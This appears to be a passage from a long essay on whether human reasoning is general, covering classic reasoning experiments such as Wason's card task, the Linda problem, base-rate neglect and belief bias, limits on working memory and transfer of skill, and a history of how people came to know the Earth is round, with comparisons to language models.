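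One popular explanation is that evolution equipped people to catch cheats. Another is that people know such rules from experience, though Ragni and colleagues note that some unfamiliar rules also work. But the two problems also differ in what participants have to work out. In the drinking problem, the rule is in force and participants are asked to look for someone breaking it. In the card problem, the rule itself may be false, and participants have to realise that they should look for a card that would break it, which most people miss. Success on the drinking problem therefore shows that people can search for a counterexample when they have a reason to, but not that they would think of doing so.

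Choosing the 3 can also be defended. Wason and Shapiro suspected that some students treated the cards as a sample from a larger collection and looked for confirming instances, as people often do outside a laboratory. Suppose a doctor thinks that everyone with a certain rare infection loses their sense of smell. Testing the few patients who can't smell is a sensible way to start. Testing the millions who can smell could refute the idea, but nearly all the tests would find no infection. This makes the mistake easier to understand, though the experimenters had told the students that the rule applied only to the four cards.

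Psychologists still don't agree on the cause. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories and called the number "embarrassing for cognitive science". Their own theory, as Khemlani (2018) summarises it in *50 years of the selection task*, is that people intuitively pick the cards that match the rule, and look for counterexamples when they deliberate. This fits a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, in which 75% of groups that discussed the abstract version solved it, compared with about 9% of individuals.

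### Linda the bank teller

The second famous problem is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear protests. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 Canadian undergraduates as a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought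 that people were judging how well each description fitted Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does.

Experts made the mistake too. The researchers gave 103 doctors short case histories and asked them to rank lists of symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and hardly ever causes partial paralysis. On average, 91% of the doctors' rankings in such cases put the common and the rare symptom together above the rare symptom alone. At a conference in 1982, some professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and they gave higher estimates.

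The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has led the opposition to this line of research. He objects that in ordinary speech "probable" can mean "plausible" as well as mathematically likely, and the feminist bank teller makes a more plausible story. A listener who assumes the details about Linda are there for a reason will look for an interpretation that uses them. People may also hear "Linda is a bank teller" as implying that she is not a feminist, in which case their answer breaks no rule of probability.

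Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of these possibilities. When they rewrote the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% still rated the second as more likely. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, instead of which was more "probable", 56% still chose the worse bet. When they asked the doctors whether they had understood that a patient with one symptom might also have others, 60 of the 62 who answered said they had. The wording therefore explains some of the errors, but many remain unexplained.

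Gigerenzer also argues that people do much better when they can think about numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman had found this themselves. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. That fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. The students almost certainly understood that one group can contain another, but didn't think of it when asked about percentages.

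Training has a similarly uneven effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rate the two statements about Linda side by side on a scale. Among students with no training in statistics, 82% made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several courses. But when people had to rank the two statements within a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science put them in the wrong order. These students knew the rule but didn't notice that it applied.

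Later experiments have mostly found the conjunction fallacy too, along with ways to reduce it. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, report that significantly fewer people commit it when correct answers earn a modest reward, and far fewer when people can consult others, particularly in groups of three. They doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. But Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, gave a slightly altered version of the problem to 2,643 pupils aged 16 to 18 in Luxembourg, and only 16% got it right.

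### Neglected base rates

A base rate is how common something is, leaving aside evidence about a particular case. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky told one group of students that a set of personality sketches came from interviews with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that it was 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The students then estimated how likely the man in each sketch was to be an engineer. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, although the first should have given much higher ones. For one sketch, which contained nothing relevant to either profession, the typical answer in both groups was 50%. When given no sketch, the students used the base rate correctly.

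Medical tests provide a more serious example. Suppose 1% of the women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of the cancers, but about 10% of the healthy women also test positive. When asked how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer, most people, including many doctors, give far too high a figure. Bruckmaier and colleagues show how much easier the question becomes when it is expressed in counts of people, which Gigerenzer calls natural frequencies. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have cancer, about 950 also test positive. So of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, or just under 8%.

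Gigerenzer argues that people evolved to learn from cases they met one at a time, and that percentages are a recent invention our minds are badly prepared for. The evidence supports his view that natural frequencies help, but not his view of how much. A review of 35 studies, cited by Bruckmaier and colleagues, found that about 4% of people solved such problems with percentages and about 24% with natural frequencies. The Luxembourg pupils answered a similar question about an HIV test, with a diagram to help them. Only 2% were right when the numbers were percentages, and 10% or 11% when they were natural frequencies. Some of the improvement may also have come from easier arithmetic, because natural frequencies already include the base rate and so leave less to calculate.

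Gigerenzer's work is based on ecological rationality, the idea that we should judge a way of thinking by how well it works in the surroundings where people use it. His favourite illustration is an experiment with Daniel Goldstein, in which they asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About 62% of the American students correctly chose San Diego. All the German students did, though many of them had never heard of San Antonio. Those students could follow the rule of choosing the city they recognised, which works because large cities are usually better known. The Americans couldn't use this rule because they had heard of both cities.

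Gigerenzer defends our reasoning well against the charge of stupidity, but he does little to show that human reasoning is general, because he says that our methods work well where they fit and may fail where they don't. He and LeCun mostly agree on this point, though Gigerenzer means it as praise and LeCun as criticism. Laboratories do report percentages, and a patient who tests positive needs the right answer even if her methods don't suit that format.

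### Belief bias

People also find it hard to judge an argument separately from its conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested this with syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Here is one of them:

No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

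This argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. If nothing addictive is cheap, then the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. A different conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is true in reality but doesn't follow from the same premises, because they could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world.

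In their first experiment, 24 undergraduates each judged four such arguments embedded in short prose passages. The researchers told the students to assume that the passages were true and to accept only what necessarily followed.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument: share who accepted it | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument: share who accepted it | 92% | 8% |

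When the conclusion was believable, the students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often. Psychologists long took this pattern to mean that believing a conclusion makes people reason worse about it. But people might just be more willing to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion. Similarly, a generous examiner passes more good essays and more bad ones than a strict examiner, without necessarily being worse at telling them apart.

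To separate these explanations, researchers can ask people how confident they are in each judgement, then measure how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones at each level of strictness about what counts as valid. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to 22 studies with 993 participants. It found that belief changed how willing people were to say "valid", but generally not how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Individuals differed, and the effect of belief on their reasoning seemed to depend on their ability. *When fast logic meets slow belief* raises the possibility that belief bias is an average over some people who go by the logic and others who go by the conclusion. If so, a figure such as 46% doesn't describe how any one person reasons.

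Some evidence suggests that people register the logic of an argument even when they go against it. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that participants were slower as well as less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. Schooling also matters. In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria met farmers with little or no schooling who declined to reason from premises they couldn't check themselves. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that content has a similar influence on reasoning in machines.

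Discussion helps less with syllogisms than with Wason's cards. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi had 115 Argentine psychology students judge eight syllogisms alone and then in groups of four or five. Accuracy rose from 71% to 78%, but all the improvement was on valid arguments. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, individuals got 51% right and groups 44%, a difference too small to conclude much from. When only one member of a group had started with the right answer, the group adopted it 27% of the time. Groups do well when someone can show the others why they are wrong, but there may be nobody who tries if everyone already believes the conclusion.

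### Humans who are not concentrating

In February 2019 OpenAI released samples from GPT-2, an early language model that could continue a piece of text in a convincing style. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, the mathematician and writer Sarah Constantin (2019) reported that the samples looked normal when she skimmed them. She noticed the errors only when she read carefully. For example, a unicorn with a single horn had four horns a sentence later, and the morning mist cleared as day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

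Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a human "on autopilot", and that people who aren't paying attention may be doing something very similar to what it did. She cites the economist Robin Hanson, who says most of his students learn which words tend to go together without learning the ideas behind them. Hanson calls such talk "babbling" and thinks it makes up a great deal of conversation. Constantin also reports interviewing job applicants who all seemed bright, though most couldn't solve a simple maths problem, and teaching schoolteachers who were witty but very bad at formal reasoning.

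None of this evidence is experimental. Several readers replied that they could easily tell from conversation how clever someone was, and Constantin conceded that her experience might be less typical than she had assumed. One reader also argued that ordinary people do have a coherent picture of the world, but don't bother to build a formal one for subjects they care little about. The argument also relies on people missing absurdities in someone else's text, which is a failure of reading and doesn't show that we produce our own sentences by the same shallow method. Even when tired, few people would write that a unicorn had one horn and then that it had four.

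The title of Constantin's essay also claims more than her argument supports, since someone who is daydreaming hasn't lost the ability to reason. She describes a gap between competence and performance, which matters when comparing a machine with how people typically perform. If anything, her essay errs by making concentration sound sufficient for good reasoning. Wason's students could take as long as they liked and still made mistakes. She also thought that effortful reasoning was generally beyond machine learning, which was reasonable in 2019 but is no longer true.

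### How much the mind can hold

Some failures occur simply because people can keep very little in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items, such as digits or words. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four, and that people exceed it by rehearsing the items or grouping them. For example, someone who recognises "FBI" and "CIA" can remember the letters F, B, I, C, I and A as two items instead of six.

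Grouping items can greatly increase how much people remember. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised recalling strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He could recall seven digits at the start and 79 by the end. He was a keen runner and had learned to turn groups of digits into race times, such as 3492, a good time for a mile. But when the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six, so his working memory had not grown.

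Writing things down overcomes much of this limit, but perhaps not all of it. In a study published in 2005 by Graeme Halford and colleagues, 30 people with university training interpreted graphs in which several factors affected one another. They had the graphs in front of them, so they didn't need to memorise anything. Most coped when three factors interacted, found four difficult, and did no better than chance with five. A person could still work through such a problem in stages, or have a computer do it, but would never grasp the whole relationship at once.

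### Skill that stays where it was learned

Chess players show the same pattern as the student with the digits. In 1973 Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds, then had them set it up from memory. A master put about 16 pieces in the right places on the first try, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master's advantage came from patterns learned by seeing thousands of games. In 1996 Simon and Fernand Gobet combined later studies and found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up even there by chance.

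Parents and schools have often hoped that chess teaches children to think, or that music makes them better at mathematics. Psychologists call it far transfer when practice in one activity improves performance in another that has little in common with it. Many small studies have reported far transfer, but children who sign up for chess may differ from those who don't, and any new and exciting activity might help for a while.

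A large English trial dealt with both problems by choosing at random which of 100 primary schools would receive 30 hours of chess lessons. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who had taken them were no better at mathematics than the others. Other kinds of training have had similar results. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined earlier reviews of training in working memory, video games, music and chess, among others. People who trained their memory got better at similar memory tasks. Far transfer disappeared once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

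Ordinary schooling seems to be an exception. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob reviewed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises a person's IQ by one to five points. The gain may not be far transfer, because schools teach reading, arithmetic and the habit of solving puzzles on paper, all of which help on an IQ test. A broad education may improve many abilities just by teaching many things.

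### Lapses and limits

Working memory mostly limits performance, since people who can't hold a whole problem in their heads can usually solve it on paper. Belief bias and the Linda problem also look mainly like lapses. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students accepted the abstract rule that two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. When doctors in a discussion group learned that they had broken this rule, they were surprised and dismayed and didn't defend their answers, which suggests that they already understood it.

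Errors on Wason's card task are harder to classify. Most people can follow the explanation, and groups usually arrive at it, so they can understand the logic. But individuals rarely think of looking for the counterexample, even after practice with the cards that break the rule. Most people are competent if competence means recognising the right argument, but not if it means finding that argument without help. Anyone who applies the stricter standard to chatbots on the car wash question has to apply it to people on the card task.

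Neglect of base rates is closer to a real gap in competence. Even with the numbers in the most helpful form, about three-quarters of people still get the wrong answer. They need a method that does not come naturally, and nobody is known to have had it before Thomas Bayes worked it out in the eighteenth century. But the gap is in knowledge rather than the ability to learn, since students now pick up the method in an afternoon.

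A single faulty ability is unlikely to explain all these errors. Bruckmaier and colleagues found that solving one of their problems was only weakly related to solving the others. The set's reliability as a test of a single ability was only 0.21, where 1 would mean that all the problems measured exactly the same thing. The figure may be low partly because so few pupils solved the hardest problems.

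The failure of far transfer is a limit of competence, and the one that bears most directly on generality. It means that people don't have a general power of thought that they can strengthen by playing chess and then use on algebra. Years of chess do little to make a grandmaster more efficient at learning the violin. But the grandmaster can still learn it with the same brain, slowly and mostly from the beginning. The narrowness of the skills people acquire therefore doesn't show that their ability to acquire skills is equally narrow.

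## Why was it hard to see that the Earth is round, and what does that show?

It can seem obvious now that the Earth is round, but for thousands of years, people who built pyramids, kept careful records of the planets and learned to predict eclipses believed that it was flat. These people had general intelligence if anyone does, so a machine's failure to notice a truth that looks obvious afterwards doesn't prove that the machine lacks general intelligence.

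This argument answers a common complaint about language models. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes Patel as saying that the models had memorised nearly everything people know but hadn't made one new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice two causes of the same symptom and see a cure. The complaint was soon outdated, because AI systems have since made discoveries. But its reasoning was already doubtful, since ancient astronomers also had relevant facts for centuries without connecting them.

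The Earth's shape seems obvious partly because we already know it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told. To judge how hard the Earth's shape was to discover, we need to look at the evidence people had before anyone told them the answer.

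### A very slight curve

The Earth is so large that its surface drops by only about 8 cm over the first kilometre. The drop is roughly the square of the distance divided by the Earth's diameter, which is about 12,700 km, so after 10 km it is about 8 m. On land, hills and valleys hide such a slight curve.

Even at sea, where no hills block the view, a person whose eyes are 2 m above the water can see only about 5 km to the horizon. The horizon is less than a twentieth of a degree below eye level, and it looks level in every direction.

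The best-known sign of the curve is that a departing ship disappears from the bottom up. For the same observer, the curve hides the lowest 8 m of a ship 15 km away. But 8 m at that distance looks about as tall as half a millimetre does from a metre away, so the observer could easily suppose that the hull had become too small to see. The observer could check by climbing a 30 m cliff, where the horizon is nearly 20 km away and the hull comes back into view. This takes little effort, but only someone who already suspects that the sea is curved has a reason to do it.

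A round Earth also seems to conflict with the fact that unsupported things fall, because people and oceans on the far side ought to drop off. To accept that they don't, we have to stop thinking of "down" as the same direction everywhere and think of it as towards the Earth's centre. Nobody in the ancient world could directly observe that "down" differs from place to place, because nobody could see two distant places at once.

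### What Aristotle noticed

The historian James Hannam argues in *Round or Square* that people have discovered the Earth's shape only once, in Athens in the fourth century BC, and that everyone who has known it since learned it indirectly from Aristotle. The oldest surviving mention is in Plato's *Phaedo*, and the oldest surviving discussion of the evidence is in Aristotle's *On the Heavens*. Hannam's claim is a bold one to base on the texts that happen to survive, and later Greek writers credited earlier thinkers such as Pythagoras. But the more important part of it, that no other culture reached the idea independently, doesn't depend on which Greek was first.

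One of Aristotle's arguments for a round Earth was that its shadow on the moon always has a curved edge during a lunar eclipse. A ball casts a round shadow whichever way the light comes, but a flat disc does so only when the light strikes it face on. Lunar eclipses happen at different hours of the night, with the sun in different directions below the horizon, so a disc would sometimes cast a narrow oval shadow.

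Aristotle also knew that some stars visible in Egypt and Cyprus never rise farther north. If the Earth were flat and the stars very distant, everyone would see the same ones. Because the view changed noticeably over a fairly short journey, he also concluded that the Earth couldn't be very large.

The rest of his case was theoretical. He believed that heavy things naturally move towards the centre of the universe, and that earth moving there from all sides would form a ball. He was wrong about the centre of the universe, but the theory gave him an explanation for why people don't fall off the Earth.

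These arguments work only for someone who accepts certain other ideas. The curved shadow in an eclipse is evidence of the Earth's shape only if the Earth casts it, so a person who lacked that idea could watch eclipses for a lifetime without learning that the Earth is round. The argument from the stars depends on their being far away.

### Eratosthenes and the nearby sun

About a century after Aristotle, Eratosthenes, the head of the library at Alexandria, worked out the size of the Earth. His account is lost, but the later Greek writer Cleomedes summarised it. At noon on the summer solstice, the sun was directly overhead in Syene, now Aswan in southern Egypt. At the same moment in Alexandria, to the north, it was 7.2° from overhead, or a fiftieth of a circle.

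Eratosthenes assumed that the sun was so far away that its rays reached both cities in parallel. The angle then had to come from the curve of the ground between them, so the distance from Syene to Alexandria was a fiftieth of the Earth's circumference. Cleomedes gives that distance as 5,000 stades, which makes the circumference 250,000 stades. Historians disagree about the length of a stade, but the cities are roughly 800 km apart. Fifty times that is 40,000 km, which is almost exactly right.

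Kiwi Hellenist's *How Eratosthenes measured the earth. Part 4* (2023) calls the usual account, that Eratosthenes got the angle from the shadow of a vertical rod, a myth that even many specialists believe. The arithmetic is the same whatever instrument he used.

Eratosthenes took the Earth's roundness for granted. Crediting him with showing that it isn't flat, as mezzacotta's *Eratosthenes’ measurement* does, is a more important mistake, because his figures also fit a flat Earth with a nearby sun. People at different distances from a street lamp see it at different angles even though the pavement is flat. On a flat Earth, if the sun is directly above Syene and people 800 km away see it 7.2° from overhead, its height is 800 km divided by the tangent of 7.2°, or about 6,300 km.

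That is very close to the Earth's true radius because, for small angles, the two calculations divide the same distance by almost the same number. Eratosthenes would have taken the result as the distance down to the centre of the Earth, and a believer in a flat Earth as the distance up to the sun.

Measurements from farther away distinguish between the two theories. The table shows how far from overhead the noon sun would be on the day it is directly above Syene.

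| Distance north of Syene | Round Earth, distant sun | Flat Earth, sun about 6,300 km up |
|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 7.2° | 7.2° |
| 1,600 km | 14.4° | 14.2° |
| 4,000 km | 36° | 32.3° |
| 8,000 km | 72° | 51.6° |

At 1,600 km the predictions differ by less than half the width of the sun. At 4,000 km they differ by nearly 4°, which an ancient astronomer could easily have measured. But a place 4,000 km north of Syene is as far north as Oslo, well outside the region where the Greeks had reliable distances. The distance would have mattered as much as the angle, because overestimating the distance by little more than a tenth would have made the flat theory appear to fit.

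Someone who stayed at home could have tested the idea that the Earth is flat and the sun is nearby by watching the sun's size. If the idea were right, the sun would be twice as far away when it was 60° from overhead as when it was directly above, so it would look half as wide. The sun doesn't shrink like this as it goes down. Anyone could have seen that, but they also had to recognize the sun's apparent size as evidence about the shape of the ground.

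### Flat-Earth astronomy in China

Some ancient Chinese astronomers did interpret shadows as if the Earth were flat. Their best-known text is the *Gnomon of Zhou*, named after the upright rod they used to cast shadows. Morgan (2018), in *A Radical Proposition for the Time and Place of the Authorship*, dates the surviving version to the first or second century AD. The University of Maryland's *Zhou bi suan jing Problem Set* includes translations of several passages and asks students to repeat the calculations.

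The rod is 8 *chi* high, about the height of a person, and a *chi* is ten *cun*. At noon on the summer solstice its shadow is 16 *cun* long, and the text states that a rod 16,000 *li* to the south has no shadow. The shadow must therefore shorten by 1 *cun* for every 1,000 *li* south. The text then says to wait for a day when the shadow is 60 *cun*, or 6 *chi*. By the same rule, the sun is then directly above a place 60,000 *li* away. The rod and its shadow form a triangle with sides of 8 and 6, and the sun's height and distance form a much larger triangle of the same shape, so the sun must be 80,000 *li* high. The text probably uses 6 *chi* because the third side of the triangle is then a convenient 10, which puts the sun 100,000 *li* from the observer in a straight line.

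The geometry is sound for a flat Earth, but the shadow rule is badly wrong. Morgan gives 1 *cun* as about 2.3 cm and 1,000 *li* as about 416 km. On the real Earth, a 16-*cun* shadow grows by more than 5 *cun* when we travel 1,000 *li* north. Nobody who had carefully measured shadows over long distances could have arrived at the rule.

The same kind of reasoning appears in a Chinese passage from about 120 BC, which Christopher Cullen discussed in *A Chinese Eratosthenes of the Flat Earth* (1976). The Greeks may have begun with the flat interpretation too. Panchenko (2024) argues in *Cleomedes and Wang Chong on the Size of the Earth* that Anaximander and Anaximenes, two philosophers of the sixth century BC, used the shadow rule on the assumption that the Earth is flat, and that the system later reached China. Much of this is reconstructed from scattered figures, and Panchenko accepts that the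 Greek origin of the Chinese numbers he studies is unproven. If he is right about the Greeks, they took about two centuries to get from the flat interpretation to the evidence in Aristotle.

Chinese astronomers argued for centuries about the shape of the sky. *A sphere unto itself* (Morgan, 2016) describes the two main theories. In one, the sky was like an umbrella above the Earth, and night fell when the sun had moved too far away for its light to reach people. In the other, which most experts preferred, the sky was a sphere all around the Earth. The Earth was flat in both. The old texts compare the Earth to the yolk of an egg. Morgan thinks this comparison was about how the Earth floats, though some modern writers take it and other passages as hints of a round Earth. No Chinese source before the second millennium discusses people on the opposite side of the world, or objects falling inwards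 instead of down.

The monk Yixing, who died in 727, came closer than most. He pointed out that the celestial pole, the point around which the stars appear to turn, gets higher in the sky as a traveller goes north, and that neither theory could account for this. On a round Earth, it rises by one degree for every 111 km or so. But Yixing asked what good such quarrels between theories did for humanity instead of looking for a third theory.

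His impatience is easier to understand given that the emperor needed astronomers to provide an accurate calendar and warn of eclipses. They could do both by studying how events in the sky repeated. As Hannam notes, believing the Earth was flat didn't prevent them from developing sophisticated and accurate methods. A mistaken belief can last a long time when people can do what they are trying to do without correcting it.

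### What changed in the seventeenth century

Buddhist and Muslim immigrants had already brought the idea of a round Earth to China, without much effect. The Jesuits, Catholic missionaries who hoped that European science would win them influence at court, brought it to a wider audience. In 1602 one of them, Matteo Ricci, published a world map with a note explaining that land and sea form a single globe. Ricci tactfully added that the ancients had called the Earth square because it didn't move.

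The Jesuits impressed the court with their successful predictions. Before a solar eclipse in 1629, the official astronomers got the starting time wrong by an hour and expected the eclipse to last two hours. It lasted two minutes, as the Jesuits had predicted. The Jesuits took charge of the imperial astronomical office in 1645, under the new Qing dynasty.

The Jesuits' fiercest opponent, an official called Yang Guangxian, argued that water would run off a globe or collect at the bottom, so Westerners living there must be "turtles and fishes". This was a reasonable objection from someone who thought of "down" as a single direction. Yang also accused the Jesuits of choosing an unlucky time for a prince's burial, and in 1665 a court sentenced them to death. The authorities spared them because of an earthquake the next day, but beheaded five Chinese astronomers who had worked with them. Yang was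 put in charge of the calendar, although he protested that he knew no mathematics. He lost the post after the Jesuits beat him in a contest of predictions.

Chinese scholars went on arguing about whether the Earth was round through the eighteenth century. The Kangxi Emperor kept astronomy out of the civil service examinations, so most educated men never had to study it. According to *Trust, Instruments, and Cross-Cultural Scientific Exchanges* (1999), European instruments and calculation methods helped Europeans and Chinese scholars communicate, but stories of sea voyages did little to convince the Chinese scholars. A theory that Western science had come from China made the idea of a round Earth more respectable. Chu (1998) concludes in *The Formation of Factual Knowledge in Trans-cultural Scientific Transactions* that the idea finally became common sense through modern schools.

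This later dispute supports the argument less than Yixing's case does. After the Jesuits arrived, Chinese scholars had to decide whether to believe foreigners who also wanted to convert them, rather than discover the Earth's shape themselves. A person can get that decision wrong for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

### The myth about medieval Europe

Educated Europeans knew that the Earth was round long before Columbus sailed in 1492. The story that he proved them wrong about a flat Earth is a modern myth, which Washington Irving's 1828 biography of Columbus helped to spread. According to Hannam, within a century or so of Aristotle all educated Greeks would have known that the Earth was a sphere. Educated Romans learned it from Greek tutors, and most early bishops agreed. The English monk Bede, who died in 735, set out the evidence in his books on nature and the calendar.

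Columbus's critics disagreed with him about distance: they thought Asia was too far away to reach by sailing west, and they were right. He survived because a continent that neither side knew about was in between. It is harder to know what medieval peasants thought, since few left any record.

The argument from the round Earth should therefore rest on people who lived before the Greek discovery or had not heard of it. Medieval scholars show instead that we can infer little about a person's ability to discover things from their knowing that the Earth is round. Bede could explain the evidence well, but he had learned the conclusion from others, as people do with most of what they know.

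### Children who have already heard the answer

Even being told that the Earth is round may not be enough for someone to understand it. *Mental models of the earth* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1992) reports a study of what children imagine when they say that the Earth is round. The researchers interviewed 60 children at a school in Urbana, Illinois, 20 from each of three grades, with average ages of nearly 7, nearly 10 and 11. The interviews included 15 questions about the Earth's shape. Many children said that the Earth was round and also that it had an edge from which people could fall.

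The researchers found that most of the apparent contradictions made sense if a child had a different picture of the Earth. They sorted the children by the picture that best fitted their answers. The psychologist Jeremy Dean gives the numbers in *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*.

| The child's picture of the Earth | Children |
|---|---|
| A ball with people living all around it | 23 |
| A hollow ball with people on flat ground inside | 12 |
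| Two Earths, a flat one under our feet and a round one in the sky | 8 |
| A ball with flattened parts where people live | 4 |
| A flat disc | 1 |
| A flat rectangle | 1 |
| No consistent picture | 11 |

Vosniadou and Brewer (1994), in *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, trace the stranger pictures to children's prior assumptions that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. A child who hears that the Earth is round has to reconcile this with those assumptions. If the Earth is a hollow ball, it can be round while people stand safely on a level floor inside it. If there are two Earths, one round and one flat, the child can accept the new fact and keep both assumptions.

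The children's pictures also affected their other explanations. No child who put people on a flat Earth explained night by saying that the Earth turns, according to Vosniadou and Brewer's *Constraints on Knowledge Acquisition* (1993). Some said that the sun went down behind mountains. Anaximenes had a similar theory, in which the sun travelled around the edge of a flat Earth and the Earth's higher parts hid it from view.

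Critics think that the questions produced many of these results. In *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003) interviewed 167 children aged 4 to 8 in East London. They let the children choose between plastic models instead of drawing, and gave them a choice of answers. The children knew roughly the combinations of facts you would expect if they had learned each fact separately. The critics also objected to the earlier scoring, because Vosniadou and Brewer had adjusted their categories after looking at the answers and had allowed each child one answer that didn't fit. Some questions also overlapped, since a child who has just said that the Earth has no edge is unlikely to say that people can fall off it.

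Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers’ representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, later gave the children's questions to 44 astronomers at observatories in Paris and Toulouse. Asked what is below the Earth, 17 answered "ground", which the researchers scored as unscientific. On the Earth's shape, the answer scored as correct was a round ball, but more astronomers chose a slightly flattened ball, which is more accurate. One astronomer accused the questionnaire's designers of "a slightly defective capacity for logical reasoning". Even using each astronomer's most scientific answers, the researchers classified only 18 of the 42 who had drawn the Earth as having a scientific picture of it.

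Children did much better when the questions were clearer. In one version, the interviewer asked them to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship. On the four questions that allowed a comparison, children aged 6 and 7 who heard the clearer wording averaged 3.25 scientific answers, compared with 2.48 for the astronomers, who were given the original wording.

The astronomers knew the Earth's shape, so their results show that the original questions can make a competent person look confused. But some of the children who described a hollow Earth may still have believed in one. The anthropologist Tim Ingold defends a girl called Darcy, who seemed to contradict herself about whether the Earth was round. She used "earth" for the round thing and "ground" for the flat one, so her answers were consistent. That doesn't settle whether she thought there were really two Earths, which is the sort of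 thing the researchers wanted to know.

Either way, the studies of these children provide evidence about how people learn an answer that adults have already given them. If the critics are right, children have less trouble understanding that the Earth is round than Vosniadou and Brewer thought. That wouldn't make the Earth's shape any easier to discover, because a child with a globe in the classroom doesn't have to find the evidence.

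### How far the argument goes

If people have general intelligence, this history shows that a mind can have it and still miss truths that look obvious afterwards. Someone who shares LeCun's view could instead use the history to argue that human minds are specialised, because our assumptions about flat ground and falling objects work well for hunting, farming and building houses but misled nearly everyone about the shape of the planet.

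That reply doesn't account for the Greeks who worked out the Earth's shape without being taught it, from the Earth's shadow on the moon and from stars that disappeared from view as people travelled north or south. Evolution can hardly have prepared them for that particular problem. If Hannam is right that this discovery happened only once, it probably depended on a favourable intellectual setting. But one case is enough to show that human minds can overcome these assumptions, even if most people never will.

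How forgiving we should be of a mistake also depends on what the person or machine had to work with. Before the Greeks, most people had no measurements over long distances, no theory of eclipses and no reason to ask about the Earth's shape. The chatbots that advised walking to the car wash could have answered correctly using only the short question and some common knowledge. Yixing is a closer comparison, since he knew that the celestial pole is higher in the sky farther north and didn't infer that the Earth is round, but he would still have needed a new theory of why things fall. People's difficulty in seeing that the Earth is round is a good reason to be patient with a machine that hasn't made a scientific discovery, but a much weaker excuse for one that overlooks the need to bring the car to the car wash.

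*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that Archimedes, whose intelligence it considers comparable to Einstein's, could not have produced a theory of relativity. Its explanation is that discoveries build on earlier ones and on evidence that takes time to collect, so no amount of intelligence would have let him skip two thousand years of work. This is convincing for relativity, which relied on experiments that nobody in his time could perform. The Earth's shape is harder to explain this way, because the basic evidence was visible without instruments.

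None of this is evidence that a machine would have done better, or could have made the discovery at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that the Earth is round, and that its developers could not keep it believing otherwise, because the truth affects too many other things, including ships, shadows and the motions of the planets. They say that if you made a scientist forget that the Earth is round, "they'd just rediscover it."

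One of their examples shows how easy it is to underestimate the difficulty. They suggest that a person might notice that the distances between three cities don't behave like the sides of a triangle. But the distances between any three cities, measured along the shortest routes, always fit some flat triangle. To detect the curve, the person would also need the distances to a fourth city, or a measurement of the angles.

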